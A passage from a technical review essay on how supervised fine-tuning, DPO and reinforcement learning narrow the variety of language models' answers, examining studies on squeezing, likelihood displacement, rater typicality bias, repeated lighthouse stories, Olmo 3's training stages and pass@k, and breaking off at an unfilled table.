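They did test the mechanism by changing the SFT stage. Longer SFT on the preferred answers, which left the distributions more concentrated, made other texts lose probability faster once DPO began. Including the rejected answers in the SFT data, so that they were no longer unlikely, made other texts lose probability more slowly, and the total probability of the top choices ended lower. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's answers over the standard model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. These results are good evidence that the rejected answer's starting probability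 matters.

It also suggests that the source of the pairs matters, because a model is more likely to assign a low probability to a rejected answer if another model or a person wrote it. The rejected answers for Olmo 3's reasoning version came from a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters, so those pairs might cause more squeezing than pairs sampled from the model being trained.

### Where the preferred answer's probability goes

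During DPO, even the preferred answer often becomes less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers.

The reason lies in $W$, the matrix that turns the hidden state $h$ into a score for each token. If only $h$ moves, DPO moves it in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's row. The score of any token $v$ then changes in proportion to

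$$W_v \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

Suppose that each row has two numbers, one for disagreement and one for forcefulness. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction (−0.2, −1), which reduces forcefulness a lot and disagreement slightly. Each time $h$ moves by (−0.2, −1), the score of "Never" falls by 1.24, the score of "No" falls by 0.2 and the score of "Yes" rises by 0.2. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, ten such moves lower "No" to 13% and raise "Yes" to 87%.

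Razin and colleagues saw this when they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Displacement is sometimes harmless. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were variants such as lowercase "yes".

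For longer answers, their theory predicts more displacement when the model's hidden states for the two answers are similar. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states over the preferred answer and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Their similarity score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on five groups of 512 pairs. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in groups with low scores. So the geometry of hidden states helps predict how DPO changes a model's probabilities. But effective rank can't replace this score, because it pools many unrelated texts instead of comparing two answers to the same prompt.

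*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same effect. They overlap, but squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is improbable, while displacement is worst when the preferred and rejected answers have similar hidden states. A remedy for one could therefore make the other worse. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers sampled from the model itself, which should limit squeezing. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of the preferred one.

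We can't tell from likelihood displacement alone whether answers become more alike. In the example with "No" and "Yes", the effective number of answers is 1.7 at the start, 2.0 after five units of movement and 1.5 after ten. Razin and colleagues say it's generally hard to predict which answers will gain probability. Squeezing is a more likely explanation for lost variety, because the answer that gains is the one that was already most likely.

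### Raters like familiar text

Squeezing can happen whatever the raters' tastes are, but the optimum depends on those tastes, and it's narrowest when they agree with the model's habits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they usually do agree. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they've met before and to trust text that is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias, and they add it to the reward:

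$$r = u + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

They also include a noise term, left out here. The first part of the reward, $u$, is the answer's real quality. The second uses a base model's probability as a measure of how typical the text is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta} \; e^{\,u/\beta}$$

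Among answers of equal quality, the bias has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. Although the raters consider the cat, hamster and goldfish equally good pets, their probabilities then move from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 66%, 24% and 11%, and the effective number falls to 2.3.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an error of 0.07.

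The 0.57 has to be converted before it goes into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, dividing by 200 gives about 0.003. If we treat the ratings as on the same scale as the reward, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives an exponent of only 1.03. That can still matter, because the total log-probabilities of two long answers can differ by 50 or more. With a difference of 50, the ratio of the more typical answer's probability to the other's would become about four times as large.

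The study gives good evidence that HelpSteer's raters favoured predictable text, but weaker evidence about why. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so part of $\alpha$ could reflect quality. The correlation also doesn't show how much variety a model loses because of the bias. Researchers could measure this by running DPO twice, once on ordinary pairs and once on pairs in which a base model assigns both answers equal probability.

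In DPO, the reference is usually the SFT model rather than the base model. If raters' sense of what is typical follows the base model, the optimum multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by the base model's raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$, and so favours answers to which both models assign high probability. Some preference data involves no raters. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, the preferred answer was the larger model's, so its DPO data would pass on that model's tendencies rather than a human preference for familiar answers.

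### Elias in the lighthouse

Post-trained models can produce a narrow range of stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five versions of the request "write a story" and prompted each model 1,000 times with each version. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of them and a character called Elias in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

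Hamilton and Mimno picked the 11 words because they were common in these stories, so that choice accounts for some of the 88.3%. But the words are rare elsewhere. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in 2,700 contemporary novels, and "lighthouse" more than 500 times.

The lighthouse is more common across the models than the character names are. Nearly all the uses of "Elias" came from Gemini, GPT-5.4-Mini and Olmo, and Gemini used it by far the most. GPT-5.4-Mini more often used "Mara", and Olmo more often used "Elara". Claude hardly used any of these names.

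To look for the source, Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four whose data is public. The table gives uses per million words:

| Word | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data | Olmo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
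| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |

"Elara" is about 90 times as common in the post-training fiction as in the pretraining fiction, so post-training data is a plausible source for the name. The evidence is much weaker for the lighthouse, because "lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training fiction and "keeper" is rarer. All these words are far more common in Olmo's stories than in any of its training data.

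The abstract points to preference data in particular. Of the stories in the DPO data, 8.0% contain one of the 11 words, compared with 3.0% in the SFT data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. But the SFT data has ten times as many stories as the DPO data, so it has more stories with these words (2,092 against 548). Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in post-training data doesn't explain how often the models use them.

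They also counted only the preferred answer in each pair. DPO trains on the difference between the two answers, so if "Elara" were just as common in the rejected stories, the pairs would do little to make the name more likely. They also didn't retrain a model without these stories. The tracing makes pretraining text an unlikely source of the names, but it doesn't establish that preference data is responsible. For the three commercial models, it also depends on the assumption that they were trained on similar data.

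A small preference among raters could in principle be enough to make answers more alike. Suppose that an SFT model uses one of the 11 words in 3% of its stories, as its training data does, and that raters choose such a story over one without any of the words 63% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the model that best meets DPO's objective would use one of the words in 86% of its stories. But nobody has measured how often raters prefer stories with these words.

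There are other possible explanations. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction or has adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid both, which would leave the harmless lighthouse stories. Also, the 3% figure covers all stories, including those where the request already set the name and setting, such as a story about a particular cartoon character. Lighthouses may be far more common in the training answers to a bare "write a story", in which case the SFT model might already write many lighthouse stories before DPO begins. The Allen Institute for AI has released Olmo 3 as it was after each stage, so researchers could check by asking every version for a thousand stories and counting the lighthouses.

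## At which stage of training is the variety lost?

Counting the lighthouses in stories written by each version of Olmo 3 would show at which stage one kind of story loses its variety. Researchers have made broader comparisons since 2023, but they disagree about whether most of the loss happens at SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. The stage matters because developers would address a loss at SFT by changing the example answers, and a loss at DPO by changing the preference pairs or the objective. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compared different models and counted different things as variety.

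### Where each comparison started

Kirk and colleagues compared an SFT model with the same model after RLHF. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Across 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF model had much lower lexical diversity and embedding distance than the SFT model, although the contradiction score hardly changed. The RLHF model's summaries were also better. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, chose them over reference summaries more often than it chose the SFT model's, on Reddit posts and also on news articles, which neither model had trained on.

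In another test, they drew 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, which applies the same scoring without any further training. When they pooled one summary per post, the selected summaries were at least as varied in wording and embeddings as the SFT model's ordinary summaries, while the RLHF model's were slightly less varied. So the reinforcement learning process itself must have contributed something to the loss of variety across posts.

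Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The summaries of each post became less varied, and worse, although in theory the penalty should preserve variety. On general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in diversity between the models. They suspect that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, work poorly on long answers.

Their main comparison begins with the SFT model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. For example, if the average embedding distance were 0.50 for a base model, 0.20 after SFT and 0.15 after RLHF, a comparison starting at the SFT model would show that RLHF removed a quarter of the variety. It would miss the earlier drop from 0.50 to 0.20, which is 86% of the total loss.

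In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) set out to measure variety at every step of the pipeline in a controlled series of models. They measured the variety of the model's next-token predictions separately from that of its generated text, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. The distinction matters because a model can put nearly all its probability on one option for almost every token and still write different stories, if it spreads its probability over several names for the main character.

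*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) places the loss at SFT for reasoning tasks. As SFT went on, pass@1 rose but pass@k fell quickly, and later reinforcement learning didn't restore pass@k. These scores can move in opposite directions if the model settles on one answer to each problem. For example, a model with a 40% chance of solving each problem in a test has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@16 of nearly 100%. If training makes it always right on 60% of the problems and always wrong on the rest, both scores become 60%.

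Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, blamed DPO, and they did start from the base model. They took 53 story prompts from Reddit and had two models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo and OLMo 2, write 50 stories for each prompt at every stage of training. Base models often fail to write a story at all, so each attempt began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. (These openings add some variety at every stage, which probably makes the loss look smaller.)

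Within each prompt, variety fell after SFT and again, steeply, after DPO, while RLVR had little effect. Recall and MAUVE, which compare the model's stories with human ones after pooling all 53 prompts, also dropped steeply at DPO. To calculate recall, Peeperkorn and colleagues drew a sphere around the embedding of each model story, reaching its third-nearest neighbour among the model's stories, and measured the share of human stories that fell inside at least one sphere. MAUVE also reflects quality, so recall is the clearer evidence of lost variety.

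Recall can fall because the model's stories bunch together or because they move away from human ones. Bunching seems more likely here, because the finished models' stories were closer to human stories than the base models' were. But stories pooled from 53 prompts can bunch together without output diversity being low. If DPO gave every story the same tone, recall could fall steeply even if the 50 plots for each prompt stayed fairly different.

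Chat templates also complicate these comparisons, as they did Klypa and Cherednichenko's. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which samples the four released stages of OLMo 2 7B, prompts the base model with plain text and the later versions with a chat template. Any loss of variety between the base model and the SFT model therefore includes the template's effect. Like Yun and colleagues, Peeperkorn and colleagues found that finished models wrote less varied stories with the template than with a plain prompt.

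### Three training routes from one base model

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They suspected that earlier researchers had credited training methods with effects that came from the data. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and 12 models that the Allen Institute for AI had trained from it along three routes.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
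|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million examples with written reasoning, from two teacher models | 200,000 pairs | Yes |
| Instruct | 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from several sources | 260,000 pairs | Yes |
| RL-Zero | None | None | Yes, in six versions |

Think, the reasoning version, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its two teacher models were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The sources for Instruct included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

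The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task, and scored them with EAD, embedding distance, the contradiction score and the Vendi score. They removed the written reasoning before scoring, so the scores apply only to the final answers.

The table shows how much each stage changed the embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks:

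| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

In both full routes, SFT and DPO together account for nearly all of the loss of variety. RL-Zero kept most of its variety, but it also stayed close to the base model in other ways. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model acting as judge rated its stories above the base model's only about half the time. So RL-Zero is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning could produce an equally capable assistant without narrowing its answers.

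Measuring every loss against the base model also makes later stages look milder, because they have less variety left to remove. If we instead compare the average score after each stage with the average just before it, SFT removed 41% of the variety in Instruct, and DPO removed 37% of what remained. (The 41% differs from the 38% above because Karouzos and colleagues averaged the percentages for each task.) In Think, DPO removed only 14% of what remained.

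The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (contested topics) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | −73 | −7 | −73 | −4 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −66 | −13 | −8 | −48 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |
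| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −64 | −6 | −39 | +21 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data moves the sharpest drop in diversity to DPO. Their figures support this for six of the 15 tasks, including TruthfulQA and CRUXEval. On the other nine, SFT removed more diversity than DPO, even in Instruct. Those nine include stories, open-ended instructions and contested topics, where people are most likely to want variety.

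On GSM8K, DPO made Instruct's answers more varied, but reinforcement learning then reduced their variety by 37 points, far more than on any other task. Instruct solved 80% of the problems after this last stage, up from 77%, but having fewer wrong answers doesn't explain the loss of variety. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, the embedding distance fell from 0.137 to 0.074, as much as it did for all answers.

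### More words, fewer meanings

The four measures don't always agree about what a stage did. Think's stories gained variety in wording and lost it in meaning, and most of both changes came at SFT:

| Stories | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

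Repetition in the base model's stories is unlikely to explain the changes during DPO, because DPO starts from a model that already writes fluently. In Think, DPO raised EAD on 13 of the 15 tasks and lowered the embedding distance on 12. In Instruct, it raised EAD on 12 and lowered the embedding distance on 14. A researcher who counted only n-grams would conclude that DPO usually makes answers more varied.

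Contradictions followed a different pattern. On contested topics, the contradiction score for Instruct fell from 1.09 in the base model to 0.93 after SFT, meaning that its answers to the same question now agreed more than they disagreed. DPO then raised the score slightly, to 0.97. In Think, the score stayed above 1 throughout. By this measure, SFT reduced the variety of views in Instruct, and DPO didn't reduce it further.

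### Switching off the written reasoning

Think's answers might be alike because its reasoning leads to the same conclusion each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on the versions after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning by giving each an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer straight away. They concluded that skipping the reasoning didn't restore variety.

For most tasks they were right, but their own scores show a large exception. The table gives the embedding distance for the final version of Think:

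| Task | Base model | Think, with reasoning | Think, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Summaries of news articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Average of the other 12 tasks | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

On the Reddit posts, Think recovered most of its lost variety without its reasoning, but its summaries were much worse. The judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% when Think reasoned and 26% for the base model. On the CNN/DailyMail articles, removing the reasoning lowered Think's rate from 97.8% to 49.6%, close to the base model's 47.7%. For these articles at least, Think without its reasoning was about as good as the base model and nearly as varied. This looks similar to Yun and colleagues' finding that removing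 the chat template moved a tuned model's scores back towards those of its base model.

Elsewhere the model lost accuracy without gaining variety. On GSM8K its accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, while its embedding distance barely changed (from 0.051 to 0.052). Karouzos and colleagues infer that the loss of variety is in the weights and doesn't depend on the reasoning the model writes before each answer. This inference is reasonable for the 12 tasks other than summaries.

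But the test doesn't rule out the reasoning format as a cause. Training Think on answers that followed long chains of reasoning could have narrowed its own answers, whether or not it later writes any reasoning. Training the base model on the same two teachers' final answers, with the reasoning removed, could test this.

### Is the training data responsible?

Karouzos and colleagues favour the explanation that two teachers with similar training write similar answers, so a model that fits those answers closely has little variety left when DPO begins. On their account, examples from more sources leave the model with more variety after SFT, which DPO can then remove. This could also reconcile some of the earlier results, if Dang and colleagues' models learned from narrow sets of solutions and the OLMo models in Peeperkorn and colleagues' experiment learned from broader mixtures.

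However, Think and Instruct aren't two separate descendants of the base model. The developers began Instruct's SFT from the Think model as it stood after its own SFT. Instruct therefore went through two rounds of SFT, the first on Think's narrow data. Averaging the embedding distances over the 15 tasks gives the real sequence:

| Stage | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.32 |
| After Think's SFT | 0.12 |
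| After Instruct's SFT | 0.19 |
| After Instruct's DPO | 0.12 |
| After Instruct's reinforcement learning | 0.11 |

The loss of 38 points at Instruct's SFT therefore combines a large loss in the first round with a partial recovery in the second. The second round made answers more varied on 13 of the 15 tasks, and on the median task it restored 40% of the variety lost in the first. Both rounds trained the model to predict example answers, so this is further evidence that SFT can increase the variety of a model's answers as well as reduce it. DPO then lowered the average variety almost exactly to its level before the second round.

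This sequence supports the idea that data matters, but it doesn't show which property of the data is responsible. The second set of examples came from different teachers, left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. Any of these changes could have broadened the answers. The number of teachers may not have been the important one, since the three sources that Karouzos and colleagues name all come from OpenAI. Schaffelder and Gatt varied the number of teachers and got more varied wording with several than with one, but they tested only fine-tuning, so their experiment can't show whether broader examples leave more variety for DPO to remove.

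The difference at DPO is also hard to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in Think, the preferred and rejected answers were both close to what the model already wrote, so the training signal was weak. I'm not sure that follows, because the pairs were fixed texts from other models, and a narrower Think model doesn't make the two answers in a pair any more alike.

Differences between the preference pairs are another possible explanation. Both routes drew on the same pool of prompts, but the developers switched off the reasoning mode when they made Instruct's pairs. They also added longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. If those judgements favoured conventional answers, DPO would have narrowed Instruct more than Think even from the same starting point. Running DPO on Think's SFT model with Instruct's pairs, and on Instruct's SFT model with Think's pairs, would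 help to separate the explanations.

Memorised test questions are a less likely cause. Six of the tasks share a noticeable amount of text with the training data, and a model that has memorised an answer tends to repeat it. But Think lost less variety at SFT on those six tasks (57% on average) than on the other nine (66%).

The models were all sampled at the same temperature, which is lower than the one recommended for the base model. This affects the size of the loss at SFT, but probably not the overall pattern. At its recommended settings, the base model's mean embedding distance is 0.37 instead of 0.32. Starting from that figure would raise the loss at Think's SFT from 63% to 67% of the average score. The comparison between the SFT and DPO versions wouldn't change, because it doesn't involve the base model.

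All 13 models have 7 billion parameters and come from one developer, and the comparison includes only one training run of each full route. A stronger test would be to fine-tune several copies of one base model on the same prompts, with answers from one, two, four or eight teachers depending on the copy, and then give every copy the same DPO training. If the data explanation is right, the copies with more teachers should lose less variety at SFT and more at DPO.

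Think and Instruct finished with similar shares of the base model's variety, 38% and 34%, although they lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that the data affects when the variety disappears more than how much is left at the end. With only two routes, one of which branches off from the other, the similar endings could also be a coincidence.

### The same stages, in the opposite direction

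SFT and DPO caused most of the narrowing in Olmo 3's answers, but Li and colleagues saw effective rank rise during both stages in Tülu 3.1 8B. During reinforcement learning, effective rank fell in Tülu, while Olmo 3 Think's answers became slightly more varied. If Olmo 3's representations behave like Tülu's, the diversity of Think's representations and the diversity of its answers would have moved in opposite directions at every stage. In Instruct, they would have moved in opposite directions during SFT and DPO, then both fallen during reinforcement learning.

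The two sets of measurements come from different models, with different data at each stage, so they can't be compared directly. The released versions of Olmo 3 would allow a direct comparison. Researchers could calculate the effective rank of the final hidden states for the base model, and for Think and Instruct after every stage, then compare it with the scores that Karouzos and colleagues have already published. Instruct's second round of SFT would be especially informative, because it made the answers more varied, whereas the first round made them less varied. If effective rank rose in both rounds, we could not infer from a rise in rank during SFT whether the text was becoming more or less varied.

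## What does a closer fit to the training data cost?

Li and colleagues argue that as effective rank rises during SFT and DPO, the model does better on data like its tuning data (in-distribution) and worse on other data (out-of-distribution). A closer fit could also make the model's first attempt at a problem better but further attempts less useful, and it could remove good answers from its output along with bad ones.

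### Performance on other data

Li and colleagues tested the first trade-off only for SFT. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B from different points in pretraining on Anthropic-HH, a set of about 161,000 chats. They measured each model's loss on new chats from the same set and on chats from another dataset, AlpacaFarm.

Models with longer pretraining had a lower loss on Anthropic-HH. The paper describes the AlpacaFarm result in three ways. In the main text, the loss increased with longer pretraining; in one caption, it levelled off; and in the caption of the detailed appendix graph, it levelled off or got slightly worse. The appendix caption is the most carefully worded, and it describes a much milder result than the abstract's "degrading out-of-distribution robustness".

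A bigger problem is that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. Every version had the same SFT, so comparing them shows the effect of longer pretraining, and the graph gives losses only after SFT. To measure how much SFT harms performance, one would need the AlpacaFarm loss of the same version before and after it. The effective ranks reported with these results are also those of the base models. They show that versions with more pretraining had a higher rank, but they can't show that a rise in rank during SFT harms performance on other data.

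Li and colleagues also fine-tuned each version on AlpacaFarm instead of Anthropic-HH. A language model then compared the two tuned models' answers to AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which AlpacaFarm training should help. The Anthropic-HH model won 14% of the comparisons with shorter pretraining and 9% with longer pretraining. They conclude that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to the choice of tuning data.

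That conclusion is reasonable, but the lower win rate probably means that the AlpacaFarm models improved while the Anthropic-HH models stayed about the same. In another comparison, Anthropic-HH models from late in pretraining won nearly half the time against the one from the very end, so their quality had stopped changing much.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, give better evidence of a drawback, because they compared tuned models with their base models. They tuned versions of OLMo 1B, the predecessor of OLMo 2 1B, that had different amounts of pretraining, and chose the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after SFT on Anthropic-HH, the version with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the version with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on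 ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a tuned model with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't see it in a 7-billion-parameter model, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

To look for the cause, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise worsened predictions of ordinary web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. SFT at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. With higher learning rates, there was an earlier point in pretraining at which the damage outweighed the benefit of training further.

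Random noise doesn't fit a model to any data, so some of the damage seems to come simply from changing the weights. If so, DPO might do less of this damage than SFT, since Qi and colleagues found that it changes the weights far less. Springer and colleagues didn't test DPO. They did find that limiting the change in the weights during fine-tuning reduces the damage but can also limit how much the model learns.

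### From Reddit posts to news articles

For DPO, there is a more direct test by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained base models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. The table shows how often a language model preferred Llama 3.1 8B's summaries to ones written by people:

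| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45% | 16% |
| SFT on Reddit | 60% | 36% |
| SFT on Reddit, then DPO on Reddit | 85% | 38% |
| SFT on both, then DPO on Reddit | 88% | 69% |
| SFT on news, then DPO on Reddit | 68% | 57% |

After SFT on Reddit posts, DPO raised the win rate by about 25 points on Reddit but only 2 on news. The closer fit didn't make the model worse at summarising news, but very little of the benefit carried over. Including news articles in the SFT data made a large difference, even though all the preference pairs still came from Reddit.

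For Olmo 3 7B, by contrast, DPO after SFT on Reddit hardly changed the win rate on either kind of text (41% on Reddit and 40% on news). After SFT on both kinds of text, DPO on the same data took it to 88% on Reddit and 67% on news. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar data therefore depends on the model and the SFT before DPO, as well as on DPO.

The effect of a closer fit also depends on how different the test data are from the training data. When Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on answers to engineering questions and tested it on cooking questions from the same website, the win rate was 64% after SFT and 62% after DPO.

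Karouzos and colleagues improved the news summaries most by training on new ones written by a larger model. They used these as the preferred answers and the original human summaries as the rejected ones. SFT on the larger model's summaries alone raised Llama's win rate on news to 83%, but they report that this kind of training also caused mode collapse, which made the output less varied.

Some of that improvement may come from how the summaries were judged. The judge compared each summary with a human one, and the DPO pairs had trained the model to move away from human summaries. That can't explain the result for SFT alone, which doesn't use rejected answers. However, the judge was also a language model, and may rate another language model's style more highly.

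### One attempt or many

A closer fit can also worsen some results on the kind of problem the model trained on. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, on mathematics problems for ten passes through the data. They sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 kept rising during training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier.

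Gemma's solutions to GSM8K problems became more alike on every measure. The model gave fewer different final answers and used fewer different sequences of arithmetic steps, and the embeddings of its solutions moved closer together. By the end of training, it assigned most of its probability for each problem to a single line of reasoning.

Dang and colleagues explain the fall in pass@k with a formula. If $\rho$ is the chance that the model solves a particular problem in one attempt, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-\rho)^k$. Averaged over all the problems, this can't exceed

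$$1 - \Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{k/2}$$

The first term in the large brackets is the square of the average error rate, and the second is the variance of $\rho$ across problems. SFT lowers the average error rate but raises the variance, because the model becomes nearly certain to solve some problems and to fail at others.

Take the earlier example of a model that starts with a 40% chance of solving every problem and ends up always right on 60% of them and always wrong on the rest. Its average error rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.24, so pass@2 falls from 64% to 60%. (The formula gives the exact value for two attempts. For sixteen it gives an upper limit of 99.9%, although the true value is still 60%, so it's a loose guide when $k$ is large.)

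The variance between problems can rise without solutions becoming less varied, for example if a model learns to solve the easy problems and stays the same on the hard ones. But in that case pass@k wouldn't fall, and Dang and colleagues' other measurements show directly that Gemma's solutions became less varied.

They suggest that the models become overconfident, and show how this can happen in a simple linear classifier. Once it separates all its training examples correctly, more training just makes its weights larger. This pushes every prediction, including the wrong ones, closer to 0% or 100%. The effect resembles lowering the sampling temperature, so one might expect a higher temperature to reverse it.

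In the language models, a higher temperature did raise pass@k, but it lowered pass@1. Averaging the weights of two versions of the model worked better:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{\text{late}}$$

Here $w_{\text{early}}$ is the model after one pass of SFT and $w_{\text{late}}$ is the model after many. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late model and a higher pass@k than the early one, and both of its scores kept rising as the late model trained for longer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the averaged Gemma model scored 5% to 7% higher than the final SFT model when a vote or a scoring model picked one answer from many. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

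The method is a variant of one that Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022, which averages a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version to preserve accuracy on out-of-distribution data. The same kind of averaging can therefore help with both out-of-distribution accuracy and pass@k. The results also show that pass@1 can rise without pass@k falling, at least in these small models.

Ordinary sampling also wastes attempts on repeated answers. Dang and colleagues got a pass@2 of at most 57% from Gemma on GSM8K with standard sampling methods. The score would have been 76% if the model had given its two most probable distinct answers to each problem. So the second most probable answer was often correct, but sampling missed it by repeating the most probable one.

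It is less clear how far this applies to larger models. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 114,000 problems in mathematics, science and code, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On competition problems, the model's pass@16 and pass@32 improved more slowly than its pass@1, but they didn't fall. Karouzos and colleagues published scores for Olmo 3 with their comparison of the three training routes. On geometry problems, pass@16 was 50% for the base model and 61% for Instruct after its SFT. Pass@k may therefore fall mostly because a model is trained many times on a narrow set of problems. Sixteen attempts may also be too few to reveal a loss.

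### Mistakes removed and good answers lost

Part of the variety lost in training consists of wrong answers, which nobody would miss. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this kind of loss from a loss of variety among correct answers. They used six tasks whose answers a program can check, and calculated the average embedding distance twice: once for all 16 answers to each prompt ($D_a$), and once for only the correct ones ($D_c$). The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

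$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

A share near 1 means correct answers became more alike by about as much as answers in general, while a share near 0 means most of the lost variety had come from mistakes.

In the text of their paper, they put this share at 83% for IFEval (following precise instructions), 57% to 64% for the three mathematics tasks, 38% for MBPP (short Python programs) and under 10% for HumanEval (also writing code). Their scores for the final Instruct model give somewhat different results:

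| Task | All answers: base | Instruct | Correct answers: base | Instruct | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
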